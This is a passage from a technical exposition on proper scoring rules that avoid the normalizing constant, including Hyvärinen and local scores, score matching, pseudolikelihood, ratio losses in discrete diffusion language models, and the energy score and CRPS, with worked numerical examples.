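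The Hyvärinen score also depends on the units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every score by 1.8², or 3.24, which doesn't change the ranking of temperature forecasters. But if the outcome consists of a temperature and a pressure, the score adds a term measured per squared degree to one measured per squared hectopascal. Recording the pressure in pascals divides its term by 10,000, which can change the ranking. Under log loss, changing the units never affects the ranking. Stretching the true and forecast bell curves by a factor of ten leaves the KL divergence, which corresponds to log loss, the same, but divides the Fisher divergence, which corresponds to the Hyvärinen score, by 100. The ratio of the two divergences is therefore not fixed, and Ehm and Gneiting show that for normal densities it can take any positive value.

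Hyvärinen shows that fitting an unrestricted normal distribution by score matching gives the sample mean and the sample covariance matrix, exactly as maximum likelihood does, in any number of dimensions and for any sample. Score matching therefore uses the data as efficiently as maximum likelihood here without needing Z, although avoiding Z is unnecessary in this case because it has a known formula.

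### Models whose constant is awkward

Parry and colleagues give an example in which avoiding Z is a real convenience. A sensor takes a reading y from the distribution N(θ, 1), keeps it with probability k(y) and otherwise discards it. The kept readings have density

q(y) = k(y) exp(−(y − θ)²/2) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ k(t) exp(−(t − θ)²/2) dt.

This integral usually has no simple formula, and it changes with θ, so maximum likelihood has to evaluate it again for every candidate value. The Hyvärinen score doesn't need it. Writing κ for log k, the slope of log q is κ′(y) − y + θ and the curvature is κ″(y) − 1, so

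S = κ″(y) − 1 + ½ (κ′(y) − y + θ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero, over n readings, gives

θ̂ = average of (yᵢ − κ′(yᵢ)).

This estimate is unbiased and takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the chance of keeping a reading y is k(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Then κ′(y) is 1 − k(y), the chance that the sensor would have discarded the reading. The estimate corrects for the selection by subtracting this chance from each reading before averaging. A reading of 0, which had a 50% chance of being lost, counts as −0.5, while a reading of 3 counts as 2.95.

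The function k has to be smooth and positive everywhere. If the sensor instead discards every reading below zero and keeps every reading above, κ′ is zero wherever there are data, so the formula returns the plain average, which is too high.

Another weakness of the estimate is that two samples with the same sum can give different values of θ̂, even though the sum of the readings contains all the information about θ in this model. Parry and colleagues find it more satisfying to apply the score to the distribution of the sum, but that requires an n-fold convolution, the kind of integration the method was supposed to avoid.

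Dawid and Musio work through a time series in which each value, given its two neighbors, is normal with mean λ times their sum and variance 1/α. The normalizing constant of the whole series contains the determinant of a large matrix, which is a complicated function of λ and α. The Hyvärinen score is

−Nα + ½α² Σ (yᵢ − λzᵢ)²,

where N is the length of the series and zᵢ is the sum of the neighbors of yᵢ. Minimizing it over λ is ordinary least-squares regression of each value on the sum of its neighbors. However, the model only makes sense if λ lies between −½ and ½, and nothing stops the regression from producing a value outside that range, in which case no estimate exists.

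Hyvärinen compared the accuracy of score matching with that of maximum likelihood using the true Z. With four mixed signals and samples of 500 to 16,000, score matching had slightly larger errors. It did slightly better when the signals came from a different distribution than the model assumed. Hyvärinen then fitted a model with 200 filters to 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural images. There is no known formula for that model's Z, and earlier researchers had relied on slow simulations or on approximations. Score matching with plain gradient descent produced 200 distinct filters.

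### Every even order and no odd one

Bernardo's theorem leaves log loss as essentially the only proper rule that uses nothing but the density at the outcome. Parry and colleagues asked what becomes possible if a rule may also use the first m derivatives of the density there, so that

S(Q, y) = s(y, q(y), q′(y), …, q⁽ᵐ⁾(y)).

They call such a rule local of order m. Log loss has order zero and the Hyvärinen score has order two.

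Their derivation extends the argument that moved a little probability from one outcome to another. A forecaster who believes q considers announcing q + δ instead, where δ is a tiny function that integrates to zero and dies away at the ends of the range. To first order, the expected penalty changes by

∫ q (s₀δ + s₁δ′ + … + sₘδ⁽ᵐ⁾) dy,

where sₖ is the derivative of s with respect to the k-th derivative of the density. If honesty is optimal, this change is zero for every such δ. Integrating the k-th term by parts k times moves all the derivatives off δ, and what then multiplies δ must be the same at every y:

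q s₀ − (q s₁)′ + (q s₂)″ − … ± (q sₘ)⁽ᵐ⁾ = −λ.

When m = 0, the equation is q s₀ = −λ. Its solution is −λ log q, which recovers Bernardo's theorem. For larger m, the constant λ must be the same for every forecast. For any two forecasts, a third density can coincide with one near one point and with the other near another point, so its λ must equal both of theirs.

The equation is linear in s, so every solution is λ times log loss plus a solution of the same equation with zero on the right. The constant λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the density integrate to one. When λ is zero, that requirement has no effect at the optimum, so a small change to the honest density doesn't alter the expected penalty to first order, even if the result no longer integrates to one. Parry and colleagues prove that all solutions with λ = 0 are scale-free, so a local rule needs Z only through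 its log loss term.

They also give a recipe for the scale-free rules. Choose a function φ of q and its first t derivatives that doubles when q doubles, and compute

S = φ₀ − (φ₁)′ + (φ₂)″ − … ± (φₜ)⁽ᵗ⁾,

where φₖ is the derivative of φ with respect to the k-th derivative of q. For φ = −½q′²/q, the first term is ½(q′/q)² and φ₁ is −q′/q. The rule is therefore ½(log q)′² + (log q)″, the Hyvärinen score. The integral of φ is the rule's entropy, apart from boundary terms. The variational equation guarantees only that the honest forecast is a stationary point, but if φ is concave and the boundary terms vanish, the rule is proper.

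The recipe also explains why the orders are even. If φ uses t derivatives of q, the recipe differentiates it up to t more times, so the rule normally has order 2t. For example, φ = −½q″²/q gives ½(q″/q)² − (q″/q)″, a rule of order four whose divergence compares q″/q with p″/p. If φ depends only linearly on its highest derivative, however, another φ with fewer derivatives produces the same rule, and the order drops to a smaller even number.

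The slope of log q alone isn't enough. If the penalty depended only on the outcome and the slope there, the forecaster could minimize it separately at each y by choosing the slope with the lowest penalty, regardless of their beliefs. The curvature links the slopes at neighboring points, and through integration by parts it brings the true density into the expected penalty.

Rules of order four and above need derivatives that take a lot of computation and are very sensitive to small wiggles in the density. Parry and colleagues expect rules of order two to be the most useful in practice.

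### The order-two family and a rule for outliers

Ehm and Gneiting started instead with a concave entropy and derived the order-two rules by taking tangents. Their theorem covers densities q that are positive everywhere, have four continuous derivatives and decay faster than any power of y, provided the derivatives of log q grow no faster than some power of y. This class includes normal and logistic densities and finite mixtures of them, but excludes heavy-tailed densities such as Student's t.

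For those densities, Ehm and Gneiting prove that every proper rule of order two comes from a kernel, a function K of the outcome and the slope u, plus a multiple of log loss. If K depends only on the slope, the rule is

S = K(u) − uK′(u) − K″(u)u′.

The Hyvärinen score has K(u) = −½u². In general, the divergence is the average vertical gap between K and its tangent at the forecast slope, measured at the true slope. A concave K never rises above its tangents, so the gap is never negative.

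This freedom is useful because the Hyvärinen score reacts violently to outliers. For a forecast of N(20, 1), a reading of 20°C scores −1, a reading of 30°C scores 49, and a faulty reading of 1,020°C scores 499,999. Ehm and Gneiting propose K(u) = −log cosh u, which is close to −½u² for small slopes and nearly a straight line for large ones. The resulting log-cosh score is

S = u tanh u − log cosh u + u′(1 − tanh² u).

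This score is strictly proper for the same densities. It gives −1, 0.69 and 0.69 for the three readings above. For a normal forecast it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), which limits the score for any one faulty thermometer. The drawback is that a forecast that missed by ten standard deviations gets almost the same score as one that missed by a thousand.

Ehm and Gneiting compared the rules on 23,691 temperature forecasts, made 48 hours ahead for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. Each of three methods produced forecasts from five runs of a weather model. The first fitted a single bell curve to the runs, with corrections for bias and spread. The second mixed five corrected bell curves, and the third used a bell curve with the uncorrected mean and variance of the runs. Their Hyvärinen score is twice the one used here, so the table gives half their values for that score.

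| Forecast | Log loss | Hyvärinen score | Log-cosh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single corrected bell curve | 2.486 | −0.059 | −0.060 |
| Mixture of corrected bell curves | 2.502 | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Uncorrected bell curve | 21.4 | 5,700 | 0.230 |

All three rules rank the forecasts in the same order. The Hyvärinen score penalizes overconfidence heavily, as the figure of 5,700 shows. If the five runs agree to within about 0.1°C and the temperature turns out 2°C away, v is 0.01 and the score is 19,900. A few such days can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, so an average Hyvärinen score may be a poor measure of a forecaster's typical performance.

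### Making the score affordable in high dimensions

The Hyvärinen score avoids the normalizing constant but requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute when there are many variables. The gradient of the energy takes one backward pass through a neural network, whatever the number of variables, but the sum of the second derivatives generally takes one further pass for each variable. For a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, that is 196,608 further passes. Song, Garg and colleagues (2019) found in *Sliced Score Matching* that exact score matching on one kind of model ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card once the data had more than 400 dimensions. For a larger model of handwritten digits, with 784 dimensions, going through the training data once took about seven hours.

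Their solution is to check the gradient along a random direction. Let v be a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of log q. The sliced score is

vᵀHv + ½ (v · ∇ log q)².

The first term needs only one backward pass beyond the gradient, because it is the dot product of v with the gradient of v · ∇ log q. Its average over random v is the sum of the second derivatives. For example, with two variables, suppose H has a and c on its diagonal and b off it. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a + c + 2b and a + c − 2b, which average to a + c. The second term averages to ½|∇ log q|², so the expected sliced score equals the Hyvärinen score.

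The sliced score therefore still rewards honest forecasts if the judge draws the direction after the forecaster has committed to a model. A single fixed direction would miss errors at right angles to it, but drawing a new direction for each outcome catches them on average. Song and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters converge to the true ones even with one direction per data point, provided the model family contains the true distribution. Using more directions or computing the second term exactly reduces the variance that random directions add. In Song and colleagues' experiments, one direction was often enough.

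A test of sliced score matching shows how far score matching can diverge from maximum likelihood when the model is imperfect. The test used a flow model trained on handwritten digits, with the pixel range stretched to cover the whole real line. A flow model is normalized by construction, so both the log loss and the Hyvärinen score can be computed, and lower is better for each. Training by maximum likelihood gave a log loss of 791 and a Hyvärinen score of −579. Sliced score matching, with the second term computed exactly, did much worse on log loss, at 3,355, but much better on the Hyvärinen score, at −8,054.

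Denoising score matching, which Vincent introduced in 2011, avoids second derivatives altogether. The judge adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the outcome y, producing z, and computes

½ |∇ log q(z) − (y − z)/σ²|².

The vector (y − z)/σ² points from the noisy outcome z back toward the clean outcome y. The judge knows this vector because the judge added the noise. Many clean outcomes could have produced a given z, and the squared error is lowest when the model's gradient equals the average of (y − z)/σ² over all of them. That average is the log-density gradient of the noisy outcomes. Their density at z is an average of bell curves centered on the clean outcomes, and the derivative of each curve at z is its height times (y − z)/σ². Dividing the sum of these derivatives by the sum of the heights gives the log-density gradient, which is therefore the average of (y − z)/σ² weighted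 by height.

Denoising therefore scores a forecast of the noisy reading z, not of y. The forecast with the lowest expected score is the data distribution blurred by the noise. If the temperature follows N(20, 4) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1°C, the best forecast is N(20, 5), and a forecaster who honestly reports N(20, 4) does worse on average. The rule is therefore not proper for forecasting y. A judge can make honest forecasts optimal again by asking for a forecast of z, but anyone who wants probabilities for the true temperature then has to remove the blur.

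Reducing the noise reduces the blur but makes (y − z)/σ² large and highly variable. With 784 variables and σ = 0.01, even a perfect forecaster's penalty is around 3.9 million and varies by about 200,000 from one outcome to the next. Scoring two forecasters with the same noise cancels most of this variation in the difference between their scores, but the remaining variation still grows as 1/σ. In the experiment on handwritten digits, Song and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 after trying eight values and got a log loss of 4,363. With σ = 1.74, which came from a published rule of thumb, the log loss was 8,082. Image generators based on denoising train at many noise levels to avoid relying on a single value.

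## Local scores for discrete outcomes

The Hyvärinen score uses the slope and curvature of the log density, and a sentence, a label or a yes-or-no answer has neither. Discrete outcomes do have neighbors, though. Changing one word of a sentence or one pixel of a black-and-white image gives another possible outcome, and a model can compare the two. If f(y) = exp(−E(y)) is the weight that an unnormalized model gives to outcome y, then

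q(z)/q(y) = (f(z)/Z) / (f(y)/Z) = f(z)/f(y),

so the ratio of two probabilities doesn't involve Z.

A scoring rule can cancel Z and still be improper. Suppose there are only two outcomes, y and z, and the penalty is the weight f of the outcome that did not occur divided by the weight of the one that did. A forecaster who believes that z is four times as likely as y has an expected penalty of 0.2t + 0.8/t, where t = f(z)/f(y). The forecaster minimizes this at t = 2, by reporting odds of 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

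### Pseudolikelihood and ratio matching

One safe way to use the ratios is to ask the model to predict each part of the outcome from all the other parts, and to grade each prediction with a proper rule. Besag's pseudolikelihood, from 1975, uses log loss:

S(Q, y) = −Σ ln q(yᵢ | all other parts of y).

If every part is a bit, write y⁽ⁱ⁾ for y with bit i flipped. Given the other bits, only y and y⁽ⁱ⁾ are possible, so the model's probability for the observed bit is f(y)/(f(y) + f(y⁽ⁱ⁾)), and

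S(Q, y) = Σ ln(1 + f(y⁽ⁱ⁾)/f(y)).

Ratio matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2007, uses the Brier score instead:

S(Q, y) = Σ [f(y⁽ⁱ⁾) / (f(y) + f(y⁽ⁱ⁾))]².

For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, either rule needs 785 evaluations of the energy, whereas Z needs 2⁷⁸⁴.

Suppose a model of two bits assigns weights of 8 to 00, 2 to 01, 2 to 10 and 4 to 11. If the outcome is 11, flipping either bit gives an outcome of weight 2, so the model gives each observed bit a probability of 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 given the other bit. The pseudolikelihood score is −2 ln(2/3) = 0.81, which doesn't require the total weight of 16. Log loss does require it, and is −ln(4/16) = 1.39.

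| Outcome | Weight | Log loss | Pseudolikelihood | Ratio matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 01 or 10 | 2 each | 2.08 | 2.71 | 1.08 |
| 11 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

By the chain rule, log loss for 11 is −ln q(first bit is 1) − ln q(second bit is 1 | first bit is 1), or 0.98 + 0.41. The probability in the first term is the total weight of all outcomes that start with 1, divided by Z. Pseudolikelihood keeps the second term but replaces this probability with that of the first bit given the second, which depends on only two weights. If the bits were independent, pseudolikelihood would equal log loss.

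If the model is correct, its expected pseudolikelihood score is 1.10. A forecaster who gives all four outcomes the same weight scores 1.39, so the divergence is 0.28. Under log loss, the same forecaster's divergence is 0.17. The pseudolikelihood divergence is larger here because it counts the missed dependence between the bits twice, once when predicting each bit.

### Rules on a graph of outcomes

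Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry give a general framework for these rules in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*. The framework uses a graph with one point for each possible outcome and a line between any two that count as neighbors. A rule is local on the graph if the penalty when y occurs depends only on the forecast for y and its neighbors. As with continuous outcomes, under mild conditions every proper local rule is a multiple of log loss plus a scale-free part.

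The construction starts with small groups of outcomes that are all neighbors of one another. Within a group B, the model's conditional probabilities are f(y) divided by the sum of f over B, which has few terms. The judge applies any proper rule to those conditional probabilities when the outcome falls in B, gives B a score of zero otherwise, and adds the scores over all groups. The divergence is then a sum with one term per group, the true probability of B times a divergence between conditional distributions. No term can be negative, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. In the two-bit model, the groups are the four pairs of outcomes that differ in one bit.

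Whether the rule is strictly proper depends on how the groups are connected. If each group's rule is strictly proper, a divergence of zero means that p/q is constant within each group. Two groups that share an outcome must therefore have the same value of p/q. If a path of neighbors connects every outcome to every other, p/q is the same everywhere, and the two distributions are equal because both add up to one. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry proved strict propriety for outcomes made of several parts, provided every combination has positive probability. Kanamori and Takenouchi (2016), in *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces*, extended the result to any connected graph, for rules built from strictly convex functions of the ratios.

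If the graph is disconnected, a forecaster can misstate the relative probabilities of its pieces without penalty. Suppose the judge of the two-bit model scores only the second bit given the first. The graph then splits into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A forecaster can multiply both weights in the second piece by 1,000, which cuts the stated chance that the first bit is 0 from 62.5% to about 0.17%, without changing the penalty for any outcome. Outcomes with zero probability can also disconnect a graph, and outcomes with almost no probability come close to doing so.

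Kanamori and Takenouchi also tested how much the choice of neighbors matters in practice. They used pseudolikelihood to fit Boltzmann machines, models whose log weight is a sum of one term for each pair of bits, with two different graphs. The first graph connects states that differ in one bit, so a state of 32 bits has 32 neighbors. The second also connects states that differ in two bits, which raises the number to 528. The table gives the average log loss on new data. For the larger models, computing this loss required estimating Z by simulation.

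| Data | Maximum likelihood | One flip | One or two flips | All outcomes equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 simulated bits, 1,000 samples | 1.49 | 4.27 | 1.70 | 5.55 |
| 32 simulated bits, 3,000 samples | – | 6.39 | 4.30 | 22.18 |
| 32 pixels of handwritten digits, 3,000 samples | – | 21.16 | 13.10 | 22.18 |

A few very bad fits raised the averages for the simulated bits. With 8 bits, the median was 1.67 using one-flip neighbors and 1.45 using neighbors one or two flips away. The result for the digits is more troubling, because the fit with one-flip neighbors was barely better on average than treating every pattern as equally likely. Strict propriety guarantees little about the log loss of a model that cannot match the true distribution or was fitted to too little data.

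### Counting fish

Leaving out part of the graph can be useful when some of the data is missing. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry consider a lake with an unknown number of fish, N. Someone catches a fish, tags it and puts it back, doing this c times in total. The number of times a given fish is caught approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ = c/N, but the number of fish never caught is unknown. The observed counts therefore follow a Poisson distribution restricted to values above zero. Because of this distribution's normalizing constant, the maximum likelihood equation for θ has no explicit solution.

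For a Poisson distribution, neighboring counts satisfy (x + 1) q(x + 1) = θ q(x), with or without the restriction. If the judge removes the line between 0 and 1 from the graph and keeps the others, one choice of local rule amounts to adding up this equation over all x from 1 upward. The result is

θ = (c − f₁)/n,

where n is the number of different fish caught and f₁ is the number caught exactly once. Suppose 100 catches produce 80 different fish, 64 of them caught once. Then θ is 36/80 = 0.45, and the estimated population is 100/0.45, or about 222. Solving the maximum likelihood equation numerically gives about 215.

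Counts have no upper limit, so the sum for Z can have infinitely many terms. Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, handle this case by replacing the gradient in the Fisher divergence with the difference between neighboring counts. For a single count, the resulting rule is

S(Q, x) = (q(x − 1)/q(x))² − 2 q(x)/q(x + 1),

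with q(−1) = 0. For a Poisson forecast this is x²/θ² − 2(x + 1)/θ. If the true mean is θ₀, its expected value is (θ₀ + 1)(θ₀/θ² − 2/θ), which is lowest at θ = θ₀. With several counts, the judge adds up one such expression for each, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of counts and the number of observations. Matsubara and colleagues use the rule in place of log loss when updating beliefs about a model's parameters.

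### A single recipe

Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, derive the continuous and discrete rules from the same two ingredients. The first is a linear operator L, which turns the forecast q into another function or list of functions, for example by differentiating it or by flipping a bit. The second is a concave function h. Writing r = Lq/q, the rule is

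S(Q, y) = h(r(y)) + L\*[h′(r)](y) − h′(r(y)) · r(y).

L\* is the adjoint of L, the operator for which the sum (or integral) of p · L\*V equals that of V · Lp for every p and V. If L is differentiation, L\* is differentiation with a minus sign, and the defining equation is integration by parts.

The adjoint lets the judge score a forecast without knowing the true p. Averaging over outcomes drawn from p turns the middle term into the sum of h′(r) · Lp, or equivalently the average of h′(r) · (Lp/p). Writing r₀ for the true value Lp/p, the expected score is therefore the average of

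h(r) + h′(r) · (r₀ − r).

This is the height at r₀ of the tangent to h at r. The tangent argument behind Ehm and Gneiting's rules therefore applies here, and the expected score is lowest when r = r₀. If h is strictly concave and no two forecasts have the same r, the rule is strictly proper.

| Method | r = Lq/q | h(r) | Avoids Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score matching | slope of log q | −½r² | Yes |
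| Ratio matching | q(y⁽ⁱ⁾)/q(y) for each bit | Σ r/(4 + 4r) | Yes |
| Pseudolikelihood | 1/q(yᵢ \| other parts) for each part | Σ log r | Yes |
| Noise contrastive estimation | n(y)/q(y), for a known noise density n | (1 + νr) log(1 + νr) − νr log νr | No |
| Log loss | 1/q(y) | log r | No |

In the fourth row, ν is the number of noise samples per observation. For ratio matching, the recipe gives half the score defined earlier, but the factor of one half does not affect any ranking.

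Since L is linear, multiplying q by 1,000 also multiplies Lq by 1,000 and leaves r unchanged. All five rules, including log loss, are scale-free in this sense. But for noise contrastive estimation and log loss, L sums the weights of all outcomes, so computing r from unnormalized weights requires computing Z. Noise contrastive estimation avoids this by fitting Z as an additional unknown. Score matching, ratio matching and pseudolikelihood require less computation because L depends only on q in the neighborhood of the outcome.

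### The pseudospherical score

The pseudospherical score is scale-free without being local. For a constant α above 1, Waghmare and Ziegel give it as

S(Q, y) = −q(y)^(α−1) / (Σ q(z)^α)^(1−1/α),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. With α = 2 it is the spherical score, −q(y)/√(Σ q(z)²). Multiplying the weights by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so a judge can put unnormalized weights straight into the formula.

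When α = 2, the expected score is minus the length of the vector of true probabilities times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the forecaster's vector of weights. The length of the forecaster's vector therefore doesn't affect the expected score, which is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. This happens only when the weights are proportional to the true probabilities.

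But calculating the score still takes a sum over every outcome. In the two-bit model, the score for 11 is −4/√(64 + 4 + 4 + 16) = −0.43, so the judge adds four squared weights instead of four weights. For a 784-pixel image the sum would have 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, so a judge who cannot compute Z generally cannot compute this score either. The score's main attraction is robustness to outliers, since it always lies between −1 and 0. The sum is short when the outcome is a single token, and Waghmare and Ziegel point to work that uses such scores to train language models.

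Kanamori and Takenouchi tried restricting the sum to neighbors and found that a connected graph then no longer guaranteed a strictly proper rule. When neighbors differ by one flipped bit, their local score compares the neighbors of an outcome with one another. The neighbors of 00 are 01 and 10, and the neighbors of 01 are 00 and 11, so the score never compares an outcome in which the bits agree with one in which they differ. A forecast of 10% each for 00 and 11 and 40% each for 01 and 10 therefore gets the same penalties as a forecast of 20% each for 00 and 11 and 30% each for 01 and 10, although the first gives a 20% chance of agreement and the second gives 40%. The rule becomes strictly proper if outcomes two flips apart also count as neighbors.

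### Ratio losses in diffusion language models

Probability ratios are now used to train language models that don't write from left to right. A discrete diffusion model corrupts real text a little at a time, by replacing tokens with random ones or with blanks, and learns to reverse the process. Suppose that at some stage noisy text z is three times as common as noisy text x, and that corruption turns z into x at a certain rate. The reverse process must then turn x into z at three times that rate. Reversing the corruption therefore requires the ratio p(z)/p(x) for each z that differs from x in one token.

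SEDD, which Lou and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns these ratios directly. Its loss follows from Nagai and Yano's recipe with the bit-flip operator extended to tokens and h(r) = Σ (r − r log r). For each neighbor, a prediction s costs

s − r log s

when the true ratio is r, apart from a term that doesn't involve s, and this is lowest at s = r. Training doesn't require knowing r. The loss is linear in r, so any substitute with the right average leads to the same best prediction. The trainer knows the original text and how the noise works, and so can calculate how likely that text was to become z rather than x. Averaged over the originals that could have produced x, this ratio equals p(z)/p(x). Denoising score matching uses the same trick for continuous outcomes, and likewise scores a forecast of the noisy data.

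With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens, x has about 50 million neighbors. An energy-based model would have to evaluate the energy of each one, while a network like SEDD's outputs all the ratios in one pass. But these ratios may be inconsistent. For example, the network may predict from x that z is twice as likely as x, but predict from z that the two are equally likely. No probability distribution has both ratios, so a low loss on the ratios doesn't guarantee that the network describes a single distribution.

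If corruption replaces tokens with blanks, the ratios turn into ordinary probabilities. Suppose each token is blank with probability m, independently of the others. The ratio between a text with one blank filled in by a given word and the same text with the blank left in is

((1 − m)/m) × the probability of that word given the visible tokens.

The factor in front is known, so the network only has to predict the missing word, and normalizing over 50,000 words is easy. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the training objective of these masked models often reduces to a reweighted loss on predicting masked tokens. This loss is close to pseudolikelihood, except that many tokens are hidden at once.

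These methods were still competitive within their field in 2026. On a standard collection of news sentences, *Interpolating Discrete Diffusion Models with Controllable Resampling* (2026) found that SEDD still had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token) among models that corrupt text with random tokens. The paper's own model produced more varied text of similar quality. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports substantial improvements over earlier discrete diffusion models trained with the same amount of computing. Its perplexities for diffusion models are upper bounds, because exact likelihoods are generally unavailable. An upper bound never understates a model's perplexity, but comparing bounds can rank two models incorrectly if one bound is looser than the other.

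Many papers instead report generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of a model's generated text under a second language model. This is not a proper score, since a model can do well by repeating a few highly predictable sentences. *UNIFUSION* (2026) therefore also reports the entropy of the words, in nats, as a measure of their variety. After 256 steps of generation, its small model had a generative perplexity of 97.8 and an entropy of 5.26, compared with 117.3 and 5.28 for DiffuGPT-S, a comparable model. A masked version of SEDD had a lower perplexity than either, but its entropy was only 5.01. High entropy doesn't guarantee quality either. With 16 steps, DiffuGPT-S reached an entropy of 5.51 by producing text that resembled noise, with a perplexity of 494.

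The change in DiffuGPT-S between 16 and 256 steps also illustrates a problem with grading such a model as a forecaster. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that the number of steps and other decoding settings change the distribution of the text, even when the trained network stays the same. Scoring the network's ratios is therefore different from scoring the text generator that people use, which makes a definite forecast only once its decoding settings are fixed.

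## The case for scoring samples with the energy score

Weather services usually run a model many times and publish the simulated outcomes, called an ensemble, rather than a probability density. Users then count how many of the simulations contain a frost or a flood. The energy score suits forecasts issued this way because it evaluates the ensemble directly against what happened, without requiring a density or the normalizing constant Z.

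Some forecasts have no density. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model in which a network turns 32 random numbers into 87 million predicted values for the next six hours. The possible outputs for a given starting state therefore lie on a surface of at most 32 dimensions in a space of 87 million. This surface has no volume in that space, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Log loss and the Hyvärinen score both need a density over the whole space, so neither can grade this forecast, although it is easy to draw samples from it.

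### Accuracy and spread

Let X and X′ be two independent scenarios drawn from the forecast Q. The energy score is

S(Q, y) = avg |X − y|^β − ½ avg |X − X′|^β,

where the averages run over the scenarios, the bars mean straight-line distance, and the exponent β lies strictly between 0 and 2. Most users set β to 1. The first term measures how far the scenarios land from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread among them.

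If the score gave no credit for spread, a forecaster of tomorrow's temperature would do best by putting every scenario at the median, however uncertain they were. If it gave full credit instead of half, the forecaster could lower the expected penalty without limit by scattering the scenarios more and more widely.

To see why one half is right, take a single variable with β = 1. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds t that separate them. Let F(t) be the forecast probability of a value no higher than t, and G(t) the true one. The threshold t separates a scenario from the outcome with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F), two scenarios with probability 2F(1 − F), and two independent outcomes with probability 2G(1 − G). An honest forecaster expects a penalty of ½ avg |Y − Y′|, where Y and Y′ are independent outcomes, so the divergence is

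avg |X − Y| − ½ avg |X − X′| − ½ avg |Y − Y′| = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt.

The integral is zero only if F and G agree at every threshold, so the rule is strictly proper.

The argument extends to several variables because the distance between two points is proportional to their average separation along a randomly chosen direction. The divergence is therefore proportional to the one-variable divergence averaged over all directions. It is zero only when the two distributions agree along every direction, which means they are the same distribution.

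For other exponents, Waghmare and Ziegel express the divergence through the characteristic function f(u), the average of e^(iu·x), which determines a distribution completely. In d dimensions the divergence is proportional to

∫ |f_Q(u) − f_P(u)|² / |u|^(d+β) du.

This formula holds for β between 0 and 2 and shows that the rule is strictly proper there, provided the average of |X|^β is finite. A small β therefore suits forecasts with very heavy tails. The divisor grows quickly with u, so the score gives far more weight to coarse features of the distribution than to fine ones.

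At β = 2 the divergence equals the squared distance between the two means. The rule is still proper, but a forecaster can misstate everything except the mean without penalty. With larger exponents, an honest forecast can have a worse expected score than a dishonest one. With β = 4 and a single variable whose mean the forecaster gets right, the divergence is −3 times the squared error in the variance, so any error in the variance improves the expected score.

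### CRPS and other kernel scores

With one variable and β = 1, the energy score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the most widely used rule for real-valued forecasts in meteorology. The squared difference (F(t) − G(t))² is the Brier divergence for the event that the outcome is at most t, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds t. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast with a single scenario it equals the absolute error.

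The CRPS penalizes overconfidence less severely than log loss or the Hyvärinen score does. The table gives scores for the same three temperature forecasts as before, where the true standard deviation is 2°C.

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | CRPS divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1.220 | 0.092 | 0.807 |
| 2°C | 1.128 | 0 | 0 |
| 4°C | 1.311 | 0.183 | 0.318 |

Unlike those two rules, the CRPS penalizes the wide forecast twice as much as the narrow one. The CRPS divergence stays the same if the forecast and the truth change places, and it doubles if all the temperatures double. The penalty for forecasting a spread of 4 when the true spread is 2 must therefore be twice the penalty for forecasting a spread of 1. Because the divergence uses a squared difference, leaving out a scenario with a 1% chance adds to it only about a ten-thousandth of that scenario's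 distance from the others.

Other measures of dissimilarity can replace distance. A kernel score is

S(Q, y) = avg h(X, y) − ½ avg h(X, X′),

where h is symmetric and satisfies one condition. For any set of outcomes with weights aᵢ that add up to zero, the sum of aᵢaⱼh(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must not be positive. If the weights are the differences between the true and forecast probabilities, minus half this sum is the divergence, so the condition says exactly that the rule is proper. The choice h = 1 − exp(−|x − x′|²), for example, never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a faulty thermometer. The outcomes can also be storm tracks or whole time series, as long as someone can supply a suitable h.

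Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules with a symmetric divergence. Among kernel scores that treat all locations and directions alike, only the energy scores change by a constant factor when the units change, for example from kilometers to miles. As with the Hyvärinen score, an outcome that combines quantities in different units still requires a choice of relative scale.

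### Scoring a handful of scenarios

A judge can estimate the energy score from a forecast's scenarios by taking their average distance from the outcome and subtracting half the average distance between different scenarios. Suppose the scenarios are 0, 1 and 4, and the outcome is 2. The distances from the outcome are 2, 1 and 2, which average 5/3. The distances between the scenarios are 1, 4 and 3, which average 8/3, and half of that is 4/3. The estimated score is 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3.

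This estimate is unbiased if the scenarios are independent draws from the forecast, and meteorologists call it the fair CRPS. If we instead treat the three values as the entire forecast, the average distance between scenarios includes the zero distance from each value to itself, which lowers half the average to 8/9 and raises the score to 7/9.

The difference matters a lot for small ensembles. Under the second formula, a forecaster who draws two scenarios from a bell curve would do best with a standard deviation 38% as large as the true one. With 50 scenarios, the best standard deviation would still be 4% too small. The fair version removes this incentive to understate the standard deviation, so a developer can train a model with two scenarios per example.

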